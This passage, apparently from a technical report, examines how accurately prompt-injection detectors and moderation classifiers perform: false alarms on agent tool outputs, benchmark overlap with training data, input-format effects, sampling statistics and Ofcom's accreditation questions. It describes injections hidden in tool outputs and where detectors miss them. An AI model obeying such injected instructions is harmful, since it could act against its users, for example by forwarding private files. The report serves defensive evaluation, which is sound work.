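False alarms on the prepared prompts almost disappeared, but the DeBERTa detector flagged the public prompts as often as before. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell by seven points, but with only five training runs, that could be chance. Both detectors also got slightly worse on text from specialist subjects. The number of hard negatives does not seem to explain the weak results on the public prompts, because the researchers also tried 100, 200 and 300 of them and found no trend in the rate on those prompts.

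This matters for any vendor's claim that an update reduced false positives. The claim can be true of the vendor's test set and false for a customer, and its size can depend almost entirely on what the vendor tested. With the DeBERTa detector's rates, the same retraining would produce these reductions on three different test sets:

| Share of prepared prompts in the test set | FPR before | FPR after | Reduction |
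|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 46.5% | 3.2% | 93% |
| 41%, as in PIDS-Bench | 38.3% | 18.4% | 52% |
| 10% | 33.1% | 27.9% | 16% |

A vendor that builds hard negatives from customers' complaints, then tests the update on similar complaints, could honestly report a reduction in false positives of more than 90%. But a customer whose harmless messages resembled the public prompts would see almost no change. To interpret the figure, a customer needs to know where the harmless test examples came from and whether the vendor trained on similar ones.

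The experiment does not show that hard negatives always fail on real prompts. Shire and Kim did not try adding examples that resembled the public ones, which might have worked better. They also used their own research detectors and only single English prompts. A vendor with more varied training data could get a different result.

### Harmless prompts with suspicious words

An older test, NotInject, contains 339 harmless samples with words that also occur in attacks, such as "ignore" or "cancel". According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), NotInject's creators also built a detector called InjecGuard. They trained it on generated harmless examples containing the words that caused false alarms, so that it would respond to a text's intent instead of those words.

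Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, ran NotInject on eight current filters. The prompts fall into three equal groups by the number of suspicious words they contain:

| Filter | False alarms, one word | Two words | Three words | FPR on all 339 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 2 | 6 | 12 | 5.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.5% |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5% |
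| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.9% |
| NemoGuard | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3% |
| ShieldGemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard (the researchers' own) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Granite Guardian flagged six times as many NotInject prompts with three suspicious words as with one. NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect result. The low flag rates of the other filters therefore don't show that they can detect injections, and most of these filters are moderation classifiers, which may not respond to injections at all.

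A low false-alarm rate on NotInject also does not guarantee a low rate on real prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, a smaller version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 23.7% of their public security-related prompts and caught 42% of the attacks in their ordinary test. They report that NotInject's creators warned it might understate false alarms on realistic text.

The test is also too small to show that a filter's FPR is low enough for an agent. Even a filter with no false alarms on 339 prompts could have a true FPR of up to about 0.9% on such text. At that rate, false alarms would stop about one in six tasks with 20 tool outputs.

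### Replaying an agent's tool calls

The tests so far used prompts that a person might type. The text an agent receives from its tools often consists instead of records, lists and short confirmations. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on tool outputs like these. All fifteen are models that anyone can download, some after accepting a licence.

To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls with no injections in the simulated data and no language model that could make unexpected choices. This produced 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks, and nobody had to label them. The same method produced 1,533 harmless outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service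 for a shop and an airline.

For the attacks, Liu placed published injections in the simulated data and ran the same calls again. Liu then identified the outputs that contained an injection by checking which ones differed from their clean counterparts. A simpler method, searching each output for the attack's text, had failed because AgentDojo changes line breaks when it formats outputs. The search missed every copy of one long attack and labelled those outputs harmless, so correct flags on them would have counted as false alarms.

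Liu also used BIPIA, an older benchmark that inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors, with FPRs measured at each detector's default threshold. For the recall figures, Liu set the threshold separately for each detector and benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

| Detector | FPR, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | FPR, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
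|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
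| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |

PIGuard had the best recall of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA, at 95.1%, but caught only 2.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo, where flagging outputs at random would catch 1%. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. Some harmless outputs scored so high that a threshold high enough to let them through also let through nearly every attack.

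PIGuard also gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every text that Liu tried, so the two are apparently the same detector under different names. Its developers had trained it to avoid false alarms on suspicious words, but it still raised false alarms for another reason, flagging almost 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which contained no instructions. It gave a score of 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

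### Blocked tasks as a measure

ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs on AgentDojo but would have blocked 69.1% of the tasks, because Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs. The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each, for which the formula for independent false alarms gives a block rate of 71%, close to the actual figure.

PIGuard flagged almost as many outputs but would have blocked 59.8% of tasks. Its false alarms may have been concentrated in fewer tasks, though with only 97 tasks the gap could be due to chance. A customer can't calculate the exact number of blocked tasks from the FPR, so counting them directly is worthwhile.

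Liu's replay did not run an agent, so it did not measure how many tasks would have failed. If a service drops a flagged output instead of stopping, an agent that never receives the password confirmation might still finish the task, or it might change the password again. The number of blocked tasks is therefore best read as the number a detector would interrupt.

False-alarm rates on ordinary text did not predict this number. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. Qualifire Sentinel flagged 18.2% of a mix of web pages, emails and software documentation, but only 0.9% of AgentDojo's outputs. A customer who tested both detectors on emails and web pages would probably have chosen ProtectAI v2, which was the wrong one for an agent.

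### Rankings that did not carry over

Liu compared rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two benchmarks put a pair of detectors in the same order. It is 1 if the benchmarks agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

| Rankings compared | Correlation | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
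| FPR on AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.67 | about 84% |
| Recall on BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 | about 66% |
| Recall on AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | about 64% |
| Recall on BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | about 51% |

A detector's recall on BIPIA barely predicted its recall on AgentDojo. Recall on one agent benchmark was also a weak predictor of recall on the other. Prismor did well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench, while Sheltron did the reverse. None of the three recall correlations was statistically significant, but fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. False positive rates were significantly correlated, so a detector with many false alarms on one agent's tool outputs will probably have many on another's.

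Two of the detectors also appear in the study by Shire and Kim, where their order was different:

| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on the ordinary test in PIDS-Bench | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| FPR on public security-related prompts | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| FPR on AgentDojo's tool outputs | 30.1% | 0.6% |
| Recall on AgentDojo at 1% FPR | 0.5% | 69.4% |

ProtectAI v2 looks much better than Meta's Prompt Guard 2 at screening the prompts in PIDS-Bench, mainly because Prompt Guard 2 caught only 37% of the attacks there. But ProtectAI v2 looks unusable for screening an agent's tool outputs, where Prompt Guard 2 is among the best detectors. Both results can be right because the two studies used different text and measured recall at different thresholds.

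Detection rates also varied by type of attack. BIPIA includes injections that ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but no other approach caught more than 39%. Whether the undetected ones count as misses depends on the customer's policy. An average detection rate doesn't show whether the missed attacks were nuisances like these or could cause serious damage, for example by making an assistant forward private files.

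Liu also tested whether two larger language models could do better if they were given the user's request along with each tool output. The models had to judge whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something else. At an FPR of 1%, the two models caught 55% and 57% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 78% and 54% on τ-bench. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender did better on both benchmarks with far smaller models. Liu used only one wording of the question, so another might have improved the results.

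### Overlap between training data and benchmarks

PIGuard's high recall on the BIPIA benchmark had seemed a good reason to choose it. According to Liu, a 2025 Mozilla.ai comparison of nine open detectors used BIPIA's email and table tasks to conclude that PIGuard was effective against indirect injections. PIGuard's developers had published their training data, so Liu could search it for texts from BIPIA.

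The search found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks that BIPIA sets aside for training and 31% of its harmless emails. It found none of the attacks that BIPIA reserves for testing. Liu's 95.1% recall covers only those test attacks, so PIGuard had not simply memorised them. When Liu added the training attacks to the test, recall rose only slightly, to 97.9%. PIGuard's advantage apparently came from having seen many BIPIA emails and tables with attacks inserted in the same way, which made new attacks in the same setting easy to spot.

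For τ-bench, Liu inserted 62 attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark into product names. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of these attacks, but only as short prompts and never inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing the other nine. In this test, training on an attack's wording did not improve detection when the attack appeared in a tool output, though nine attacks are a small sample.

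Horizon-Labs publishes the script that assembles its detector's training set. Liu searched the five data sets in the training set that contain injections in documents or tool outputs, and found none of the attacks from BIPIA or InjecAgent and none of AgentDojo's attack templates. But Horizon-Labs had trained the detector on attacks inside structured tool outputs, and the detector had the best recall on both agent benchmarks. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs.

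That explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs, but they are the only two detectors whose developers published enough data to check. The others fit it less well. Sheltron's developers say they trained it on agent data, but it caught only 20.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 caught more than half on both agent benchmarks, though its documentation mentions no such training. Liu's search also found only exact copies, so it could have missed reworded versions of benchmark texts.

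*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which compares fifteen filters, also reports that two of its test sets overlap with training data, one by at least 27.1% and the other by at least 21.3%. Tests can overstate a detector's accuracy even without exact overlap. Researchers usually train a detector on part of each data set and test it on the rest. A study by Fomin, cited in *GuardNet* (2026), compared this method with a stricter one that keeps an entire data set out of training. The usual method overstated AUC, the probability that a detector scores an attack higher than a harmless text, by up to 8.4 percentage points.

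A vendor's test on texts from the same sources as its training data can therefore be correct and still overestimate how well the detector will work for a new customer. If the vendor doesn't publish its training data, customers can't search for overlap as Liu did, but they can test on their own recent tool outputs, which the vendor is unlikely to have trained on.

### How the input format changes the errors

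AgentDojo presents tool outputs as lists of field names and values, such as "message: Password updated". When Liu removed the field names and kept the values, PIGuard's false positive rate (FPR) on the AgentDojo test dropped from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its recall at the default threshold hardly changed. Removing links, badges and table code from software documentation cut PIGuard's FPR on that documentation from 24.6% to 5.6%.

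Sheltron accepts a label for a text's source. Labelling τ-bench's harmless outputs as tool results instead of "other" reduced Sheltron's false positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. A customer who omitted the right label could conclude that the detector was useless.

Shire and Kim wrapped harmless security-related prompts in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. Their DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of the wrapped prompts, compared with 38% of the full set of prompts in plain form.

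These results mean that false alarms can rise or fall even if the vendor doesn't change the detector. If a company switches its agent to a new calendar tool that returns the same appointments in another format, the detector's FPR may change on the day of the switch. The company could easily mistake this for a silent update by the vendor.

Cleaning up the format is an easy way to reduce false alarms at the default threshold, but it did not make a poor detector suitable for agents. With the field names removed, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo's attacks at an FPR of 1%. Using the correct label lowered Sheltron's recall on AgentDojo at that FPR from 30.3% to 20.1%. Customers therefore need to measure both false alarms and missed attacks again after changing the format.

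### How far the replay results apply

Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks. Real attackers can adapt to a particular detector, so the recall figures are upper limits. The false positive rates are more reliable because they do not depend on what attackers do.

The thresholds also favoured the detectors, because Liu chose each one using the same harmless texts that were in the recall test. A customer has to set the threshold in advance. On AgentDojo, 1% of those harmless texts is about six outputs, so a few unusual scores can change the threshold a lot. For one of the larger language models, the 95% interval for recall ran from 27% to 75%.

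Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and real tools return longer and messier text. Liu chose where to put the attacks in τ-bench, and other placements could have favoured other detectors. The study is a single-author preprint, and Liu discloses that an AI assistant implemented the experiments and drafted the text under Liu's direction. The code is public, so others can check the results.

### Evidence on commercial services

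Neither of the two main studies tested Microsoft's Prompt Shields, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, Google's Model Armor or Lakera Guard. Liu left out commercial services because they are closed. The results for open detectors show what can go wrong, but not which of these services has the problem.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) tested services from Microsoft and Amazon as content filters, not as injection detectors, so its results don't measure the FPR of Prompt Shields or of Amazon's injection detector on an agent's tool outputs. On two sets of harmless legal text, Azure Content Safety flagged nothing, while Bedrock Guardrails flagged 6.7% of one set and 3.6% of the other. Llama Guard 2, an open model, flagged 87.5% of the first set. As with NotInject, an FPR of zero is good only if the filter also catches harmful requests on the same subject.

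Vendors may also find it hard to measure how often their filters make mistakes after release. Some business customers' contracts prevent a vendor's staff from reading their messages, so the vendor can count how often its filter flags something but can't check whether the flags are right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) describe this problem in *CorrectGuard* and warn that tests before release may not reliably predict performance afterwards. All three work at Microsoft, but they tested three open models as stand-ins for closed services.

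Across 13 public data sets of attacks, harmful requests and harmless text, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard missed on average 49% of the items it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% of the rest. IBM's Granite Guardian missed 59% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers then used another language model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each verdict was correct, so that nobody would have to read the messages. They gave it ten labelled examples, none from the data set under test. It judged 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts correctly, compared with 58% if it had assumed that every verdict was right.

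The method was less dependable for the third filter, Qwen3Guard. The best version improved on trusting the filter by 11 points on average, but it helped on only 6 of the 13 data sets. Some customers don't allow even a machine to read their text, so the researchers also tested the method with coded fingerprints in place of the messages. The gain was then at most three points for any filter. A customer that is allowed to read its own agent's tool outputs can label a sample directly and get evidence about the filter's errors that the vendor may not be able to collect.

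## Testing a filter before buying it

A company that can read its own messages can measure a filter before paying for it. Suppose the service from the earlier example, with 1,000,000 messages a month, about 5,000 of them harmful, is considering a moderation classifier whose vendor offers a trial. It needs a written policy, a labelled sample of its own traffic, and a month in which the filter scores messages without blocking any. A company choosing an injection detector for an agent can get harmless test items by replaying tool calls, as Liu did, and then do the same arithmetic.

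### The policy and the sample

The service first writes a policy defining what it considers harmful, since every error rate depends on that definition. The policy should settle the cases that filters often get wrong, such as a user who quotes a slur in order to report it, or friends who threaten each other during a game. If the vendor's "harassment" category covers more than the policy forbids, the extra flags are false positives for this service. Two people can label the same 200 messages using a draft of the policy, discuss each disagreement and clarify the wording. They should leave those messages out of the test.

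The service then draws messages at random from a full month, so that the sample includes nights and weekends. Messages from one user tend to resemble each other, so ten messages from one person carry less information than one message from each of ten people. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per user and ρ is the correlation between the filter's errors on them. With ten messages per user and a correlation of 0.1, 6,100 messages are equivalent to about 3,200 independent ones. Taking one message per user avoids the problem but underrepresents prolific users.

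A random sample also contains too few messages in less common languages. Suppose 80% of messages are in English, 15% in Spanish and 5% in Arabic. A sample of 6,100 harmless messages would include about 305 in Arabic. If the filter flagged three of those, the Arabic FPR could be from about 0.3% to 2.9%. The service therefore draws extra Spanish and Arabic messages, and weights each language by its share of the traffic when it calculates the overall rate. If the FPR is 1% in English and Spanish and 2% in Arabic, the overall FPR is 1.05%, whereas a plain average of the three rates would give 1.33%.

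Sampling by group is harder because services rarely know their users' religion or sexuality. A service can use a list of names for a group to find messages that mention it, but this will miss coded insults and most messages that members of the group write about other subjects.

The test below needs 400 harmful messages, but its sample of about 12,260 random messages would contain only about 60, so the service has to search for the rest separately. It can take them from user reports, moderators' past removals and another filter's flags. It cannot take them from the flags of the filter it is testing, because that filter has already caught those messages and its recall on them would be 100%.

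### Two labels for each message

Two people fluent in the language label each message without seeing the filter's score or each other's label, and a third person settles any disagreements. If each labeller makes independent mistakes on 1% of messages, the two will disagree on about 2% and make the same mistake on only about 0.01%. Real mistakes are less independent. For example, two people who don't know a dialect may both read a friendly phrase as abuse.

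OpenAI has good reason not to judge labellers by their overall rate of agreement. Two people who each marked a random 1% of messages as harmful, without reading any, would agree on 98% of messages. A better measure is the share of messages both people called harmful, out of those that at least one of them did. For the two random labellers, it is about 0.5%.

Even a small labelling error can account for a filter's entire measured error rate. If a test set contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless messages, and the labellers get 1% of each kind wrong, 10 harmful messages are labelled "harmless". A filter that makes no mistakes will flag those 10, so its measured false positive rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%, although its true rate is zero.

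On a random sample of traffic, the same error hardly affects the FPR, because there are so few harmful messages to mislabel, but it badly distorts the estimate of recall. If labellers wrongly called 1% of the month's 995,000 harmless messages harmful, they would create 9,950 false "harmful" labels, about twice the number of genuine ones. The filter would flag about 100 of the mislabelled messages and 4,750 of the 5,000 genuinely harmful ones. Its measured recall would be 4,850 out of 14,950, or 32%, although its true recall is 95%.

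A third person should therefore recheck every message whose final label is "harmful", at least in the random sample. Rechecking false positives is worthwhile too, as the wrong labels in *Lost in Moderation* showed. But a service that rechecks only the messages on which the filter and the label disagree will make the filter look better than it is, because it will correct the labels that wrongly counted against the filter but not those that wrongly counted in its favour. Rechecking a random sample of the messages on which they agree gives an estimate of how many labels wrongly favour the filter.

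### Choosing the threshold on one half

The service now splits its sample into two halves, each with about 6,100 harmless and 200 harmful messages. It keeps all sampled messages from the same user in the same half, and does the same with copies of the same spam message.

It chooses the threshold on the first half. The cost formula from *Safety-Flag* counts each miss as equal to λ false alarms. Multiplying that cost by a million messages gives the monthly damage, in units of one false alarm:

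| Threshold | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Damage if λ = 50 | Damage if λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 196 of 200 | 122 of 6,100 | 24,900 | 39,900 |
| 0.7 | 192 of 200 | 58 of 6,100 | 19,500 | 49,500 |
| 0.9 | 172 of 200 | 18 of 6,100 | 37,900 | 142,900 |

A service would choose a threshold of 0.7 if it considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms, or 0.5 if it considers one miss as bad as 200.

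The results from the first half overstate how well the chosen threshold works, because the service picked it for doing well on those messages. The effect is small with three thresholds, but it grows if the service tries a hundred thresholds for each of five vendors. The second half gives a fair estimate because the service didn't use it to choose the threshold. Suppose that at 0.7 the filter catches 190 of the 200 harmful messages in the second half and flags 61 of the 6,100 harmless ones. The service should then report a recall of 95% and an FPR of 1%, not the slightly better figures from the first half. If it dislikes the result and changes the threshold, it needs fresh messages for the next measurement.

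### How many messages each question needs

The number of messages depends on the question. These figures all use 95% confidence and assume independent messages:

| Question | Messages needed |
|---|---|
| Is the FPR below 1%? | 299 harmless, with none flagged |
| Is the FPR below 0.1%? | 2,995 harmless, with none flagged |
| What is the FPR, to within 0.25 points, if it is about 1%? | about 6,100 harmless |
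| What is the recall, to within about three points, if it is about 95%? | 200 harmful |
| Is the FPR 2% for one group and 1% for another? | about 2,300 harmless per group |
| Is recall 95% for one group and 90% for another? | about 430 harmful per group |

The first figure comes from calculating how likely a bad filter is to produce a clean result. If the true FPR were 1%, the chance that all 299 harmless messages would pass is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. More generally, if a filter makes no errors on n messages, its true error rate is probably below roughly 3/n. If the filter flags one harmless message, the service would need 473 messages to support the same claim.

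This short test rejects many good filters. A filter with an FPR of 0.5% has only about a 22% chance of flagging none of the 299 messages. The test suits a first round, when a customer wants to drop the worst of several filters with little effort. An agent that screens 20 tool outputs per task needs a filter with an FPR nearer 0.1%, and testing for that takes roughly ten times as many harmless items.

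To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, the formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For an FPR of 1% and a margin of 0.25 points, it gives 6,085. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages.

If a filter catches 190 of 200 harmful messages, the Wilson method gives a confidence interval of about 91% to 97% for its recall. This method works better than the simplest formula when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If another vendor's filter caught 194 of the same 200, the two intervals would overlap. But because both filters scored the same messages, the customer can compare them using the messages that only one of them caught, which is much more sensitive than comparing the intervals.

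Comparing two groups takes more messages than many customers expect:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For FPRs of 2% and 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 harmless messages per group. The second half of the sample contains about 915 in Spanish and 305 in Arabic, so the service has to add about 1,400 Spanish and 2,000 Arabic ones. The whole test then uses about 16,000 messages. Labeling each message twice, at 15 seconds a label, takes about 133 hours before any rechecking.

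Testing many groups raises the risk of a false discovery. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. A customer can require stronger evidence from each comparison by dividing the 5% error allowance among the ten, but this raises the sample needed from 2,300 to about 3,900 harmless messages per group.

Differences in recall are even harder to measure. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a customer would need roughly 86,000 random messages about one group to find 430 harmful ones. Few customers can afford that, so most will depend on searches for harmful examples and on swap tests.

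### Why missed harm is hard to count

The 200 harmful messages in the second half came mostly from user reports, moderators' removals and another filter's flags. Harm that nobody reported and no filter flagged is missing from them, and the new filter may miss it too. The customer can also estimate recall from the trial month, when the vendor's filter scores all 1,000,000 messages and flags 14,700 of them.

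The flagged messages are easy to check. Labelling a random sample of 400 would show that about 32% are harmful, give or take five points. Suppose the service labels all 14,700 and finds that 4,750 are harmful.

It then labels 2,000 random messages from the 985,300 that the filter passed, and finds nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.15% of the passed messages, or about 1,480, could still be harmful. Recall could therefore be as low as 4,750 out of 6,230, or 76%.

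In the running example, the filter missed 250 messages, or about one in 3,900 of those it passed. A sample of 2,000 passed messages would contain none of them about 60% of the time. To find ten, the service would have to label about 39,400 passed messages, and it could then estimate recall only as between about 91% and 97.5%. This estimate is no more precise than the one from 200 known harmful messages, but it covers harm that nobody had noticed.

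#### Sampling by score or with a second filter

A service can find more misses with the same number of labels by checking messages where misses are most likely. These include messages that score just below the threshold and messages that a second filter flags but the first one passes. The second filter could come from another vendor, or be a general-purpose language model given the service's written policy.

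Suppose these two sources together contain 20,300 of the passed messages, including 200 of the 250 misses. The service labels one in ten of them and one in 500 of the other 965,000:

| Passed messages | Total | Labelled | Found harmful | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 20,300 | 2,030 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| All others | 965,000 | 1,930 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

As with items chosen by active learning, the service has to weight the labelled messages to correct for uneven sampling, so each suspicious message counts 10 times and any other message 500 times. These weights give an estimate of 200 missed harmful messages and a recall of 4,750 out of 4,950, or 96%. Without them, the service would apply the share of harmful messages among the labelled ones (20 of 3,960) to all 985,300 passed messages. It would then conclude that the filter had missed about 5,000 and estimate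 its recall at 49%.

The weights don't remove the uncertainty about the other 965,000 messages. None of the 1,930 labelled from that group was harmful, but by the 3/n rule, up to 1,500 of the 965,000 could be. If the service labelled ten times as many and still found none harmful, that limit would fall to 150. Targeted sampling therefore makes the most likely figure for recall more accurate and collects misses for the service to study, but it barely improves the worst-case figure.

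The second filter can replace the labels on those messages only if the two filters make independent mistakes. Suppose the second filter finds 4,000 harmful messages, and the first filter flagged 3,900 of them. That suggests a recall of 97.5% for the first filter. But if both filters tend to miss the same coded insults, the harmful messages that the second filter catches are the easier ones to detect, and 97.5% overstates the first filter's true recall, which here is 95%.

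### Audits that save queries

The service needs thousands of labels, but researchers who audit filters from outside often start with a data set that someone else has labelled. They may instead be limited by how many texts they can send to the filter. *Lost in Moderation* took about five million queries. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of queries with a method called BAFA.

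BAFA estimates how much better a filter ranks texts about one group than texts about another. Within each group, it uses the probability that a harmful text outscores a harmless one, and the target is the gap between the two probabilities. The method works in rounds:

1. It sends the filter a small starting set that covers both groups and both labels.
2. It trains two small language models to reproduce the filter's scores on those texts to within a tolerance. One model also makes the gap between the groups as large as the scores allow, and the other makes it as small as they allow. The filter's real gap should lie between the two.
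3. It finds the texts on which the two models disagree most and sends those to the filter next.
4. It retrains both models with the new scores, and stops once the two gaps are close enough together.

Step 3 saves queries because a text that both models score alike would barely narrow the range. The researchers compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group:

| Test | Allowed error in the gap | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling | Saving |
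|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 41-fold |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 5.7-fold |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5-fold |
| GPT-4.1-mini, judging occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 1.4-fold |

The researchers measured the 41-fold saving on a classifier they had deliberately biased, so that they would have a known, severe fault to look for. They trained a version of HateBERT, a language model adapted to hateful text, on data in which they had flipped the labels of comments about marginalised groups, and this produced a gap of about 0.14. A commercial filter's bias may be smaller and less regular. In the GPT-4.1-mini test, the gap between men and women was only 0.02 to 0.045, and the saving was at most fivefold. For the first 100 to 120 queries of that test, BAFA was less accurate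 than ordinary sampling.

The 41-fold figure is also uncertain. Over 20 runs, the 95% interval was 1,268 to 7,652 queries for stratified sampling and 98 to 190 for BAFA. The researchers also counted queries until the average error fell below the limit, which required knowing the true gap. An auditor of a real filter must judge the error from the distance between the two models alone. On the hate-speech test, the true gap lay within BAFA's range 95.4% of the time, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs much more from the small models that BAFA trains.

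The service choosing a filter would save little by using BAFA. The method reduces queries but not labelling, because it assumes that every text in the pool, about 50,000 in each test, already has a label and a group. Queries to OpenAI's moderation endpoint are already free, while BAFA needs repeated model training, which Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of time and computing power. The method suits an auditor who has a large labelled collection, faces strict query limits and wants to repeat the same audit often. It measures how well a filter ranks texts about each group, so a customer who has already chosen a threshold would still need to measure each group's FPR at that threshold. The researchers think the approach could extend to differences in FPR between groups, but they did not test this.

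### What Ofcom asks about accuracy and bias

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, has published illustrative questions that any customer could put to a vendor. They appear in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), which accompanies Ofcom's advice to the government on minimum standards of accuracy for tools that detect terrorism or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA). Ofcom could require a platform to use an accredited tool. The questions don't cover filters for insults or prompt injections, but most would make sense for those too.

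Developers would score 0, 1 or 5 points on each question, depending on their evidence. The false positive rate is the only mandatory performance measure, and developers would have to report its mean and variance. To earn five points, they would need independently verified results from large, representative tests, with false positives broken down by content type, language and scenario where relevant. A test on a narrow data set without such a breakdown would earn one point.

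Other questions cover matters that decide whether a test result will hold for a new customer:

| Subject | Evidence that Ofcom might expect for full marks |
|---|---|
| Labels | Several checks by a diverse group of moderators |
| Test data | Regular updates, and a wide range of harms, cultures and languages |
| Difficult cases | Known situations with more errors, and what the developer did about them |
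| Human judgement | Close agreement with expert reviewers, including on nuanced cases |
| Performance over time | Studies over an extended period, preferably more than a year |
| Retraining | Fairness audits afterwards, and independent confirmation that bias has not returned |

None of the vendors discussed earlier publishes all of this, but a customer can ask for it. If a vendor refuses to give its false positive rate for each language, that is useful to know before signing.

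Accreditation would not replace a customer's own test. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom preferred an audit of developers' evidence and rejected mandatory independent testing. An auditor could confirm that a developer measured a 0.5% false positive rate carefully, but the figure would still describe the developer's test data. According to Ofcom's *Annex 7 summary of consultation responses*, the National Crime Agency recommended stating the ratio of harmless to illegal content in test sets. Without that ratio, a customer cannot convert a reported precision into the precision to expect on real traffic.

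In 2025, Ofcom, whose codes of practice recommend measures for platforms, proposed that some larger platforms assess whether suitable automated tools exist for detecting fraud, grooming, encouragement of suicide and child sexual abuse material, and use them if they do. *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (Society for Computers & Law, 2025), by the lawyer Graham Smith, examines the draft criteria, under which a platform would have to test its tool with "appropriate" measures and strike an appropriate balance between precision and recall. To set that balance, it would consider how common the illegal content is on its service, what proportion of detected content is a false positive, and how well it can find those mistakes. People would have to review an appropriate proportion of what the tool detects.

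The draft set no numerical limits. Smith objects that two similar platforms could reach completely different conclusions about how much lawful speech they may wrongly block, and that users could not predict the result. Ofcom acknowledged that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. In the worked example, about 68% of the filter's flags are wrong at a threshold of 0.7 and about 80% are wrong at 0.5, and the draft criteria provide no way to decide which is acceptable.

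A fixed limit on false positives would work badly for some harms and services, because a platform with many reviewers can tolerate wrong flags that would be harmful on one that deletes posts automatically. Ofcom could partly address Smith's objection without a fixed limit by requiring platforms to publish their measured false positive rates.

Ofcom has since moved towards more specific instructions. *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) lists amendments to four codes and a new code on proactive technologies, which the government laid before Parliament on 16 November 2026. In a ministerial statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, Murray (2026) explains that Ofcom now recommends automated detection of abuse images that nobody has identified before. Known images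 are easier to detect, because a platform can compare uploads with a database of digital fingerprints. A tool that looks for new images has to judge each one, so it raises the same questions about false positives and missed harm as a moderation classifier.

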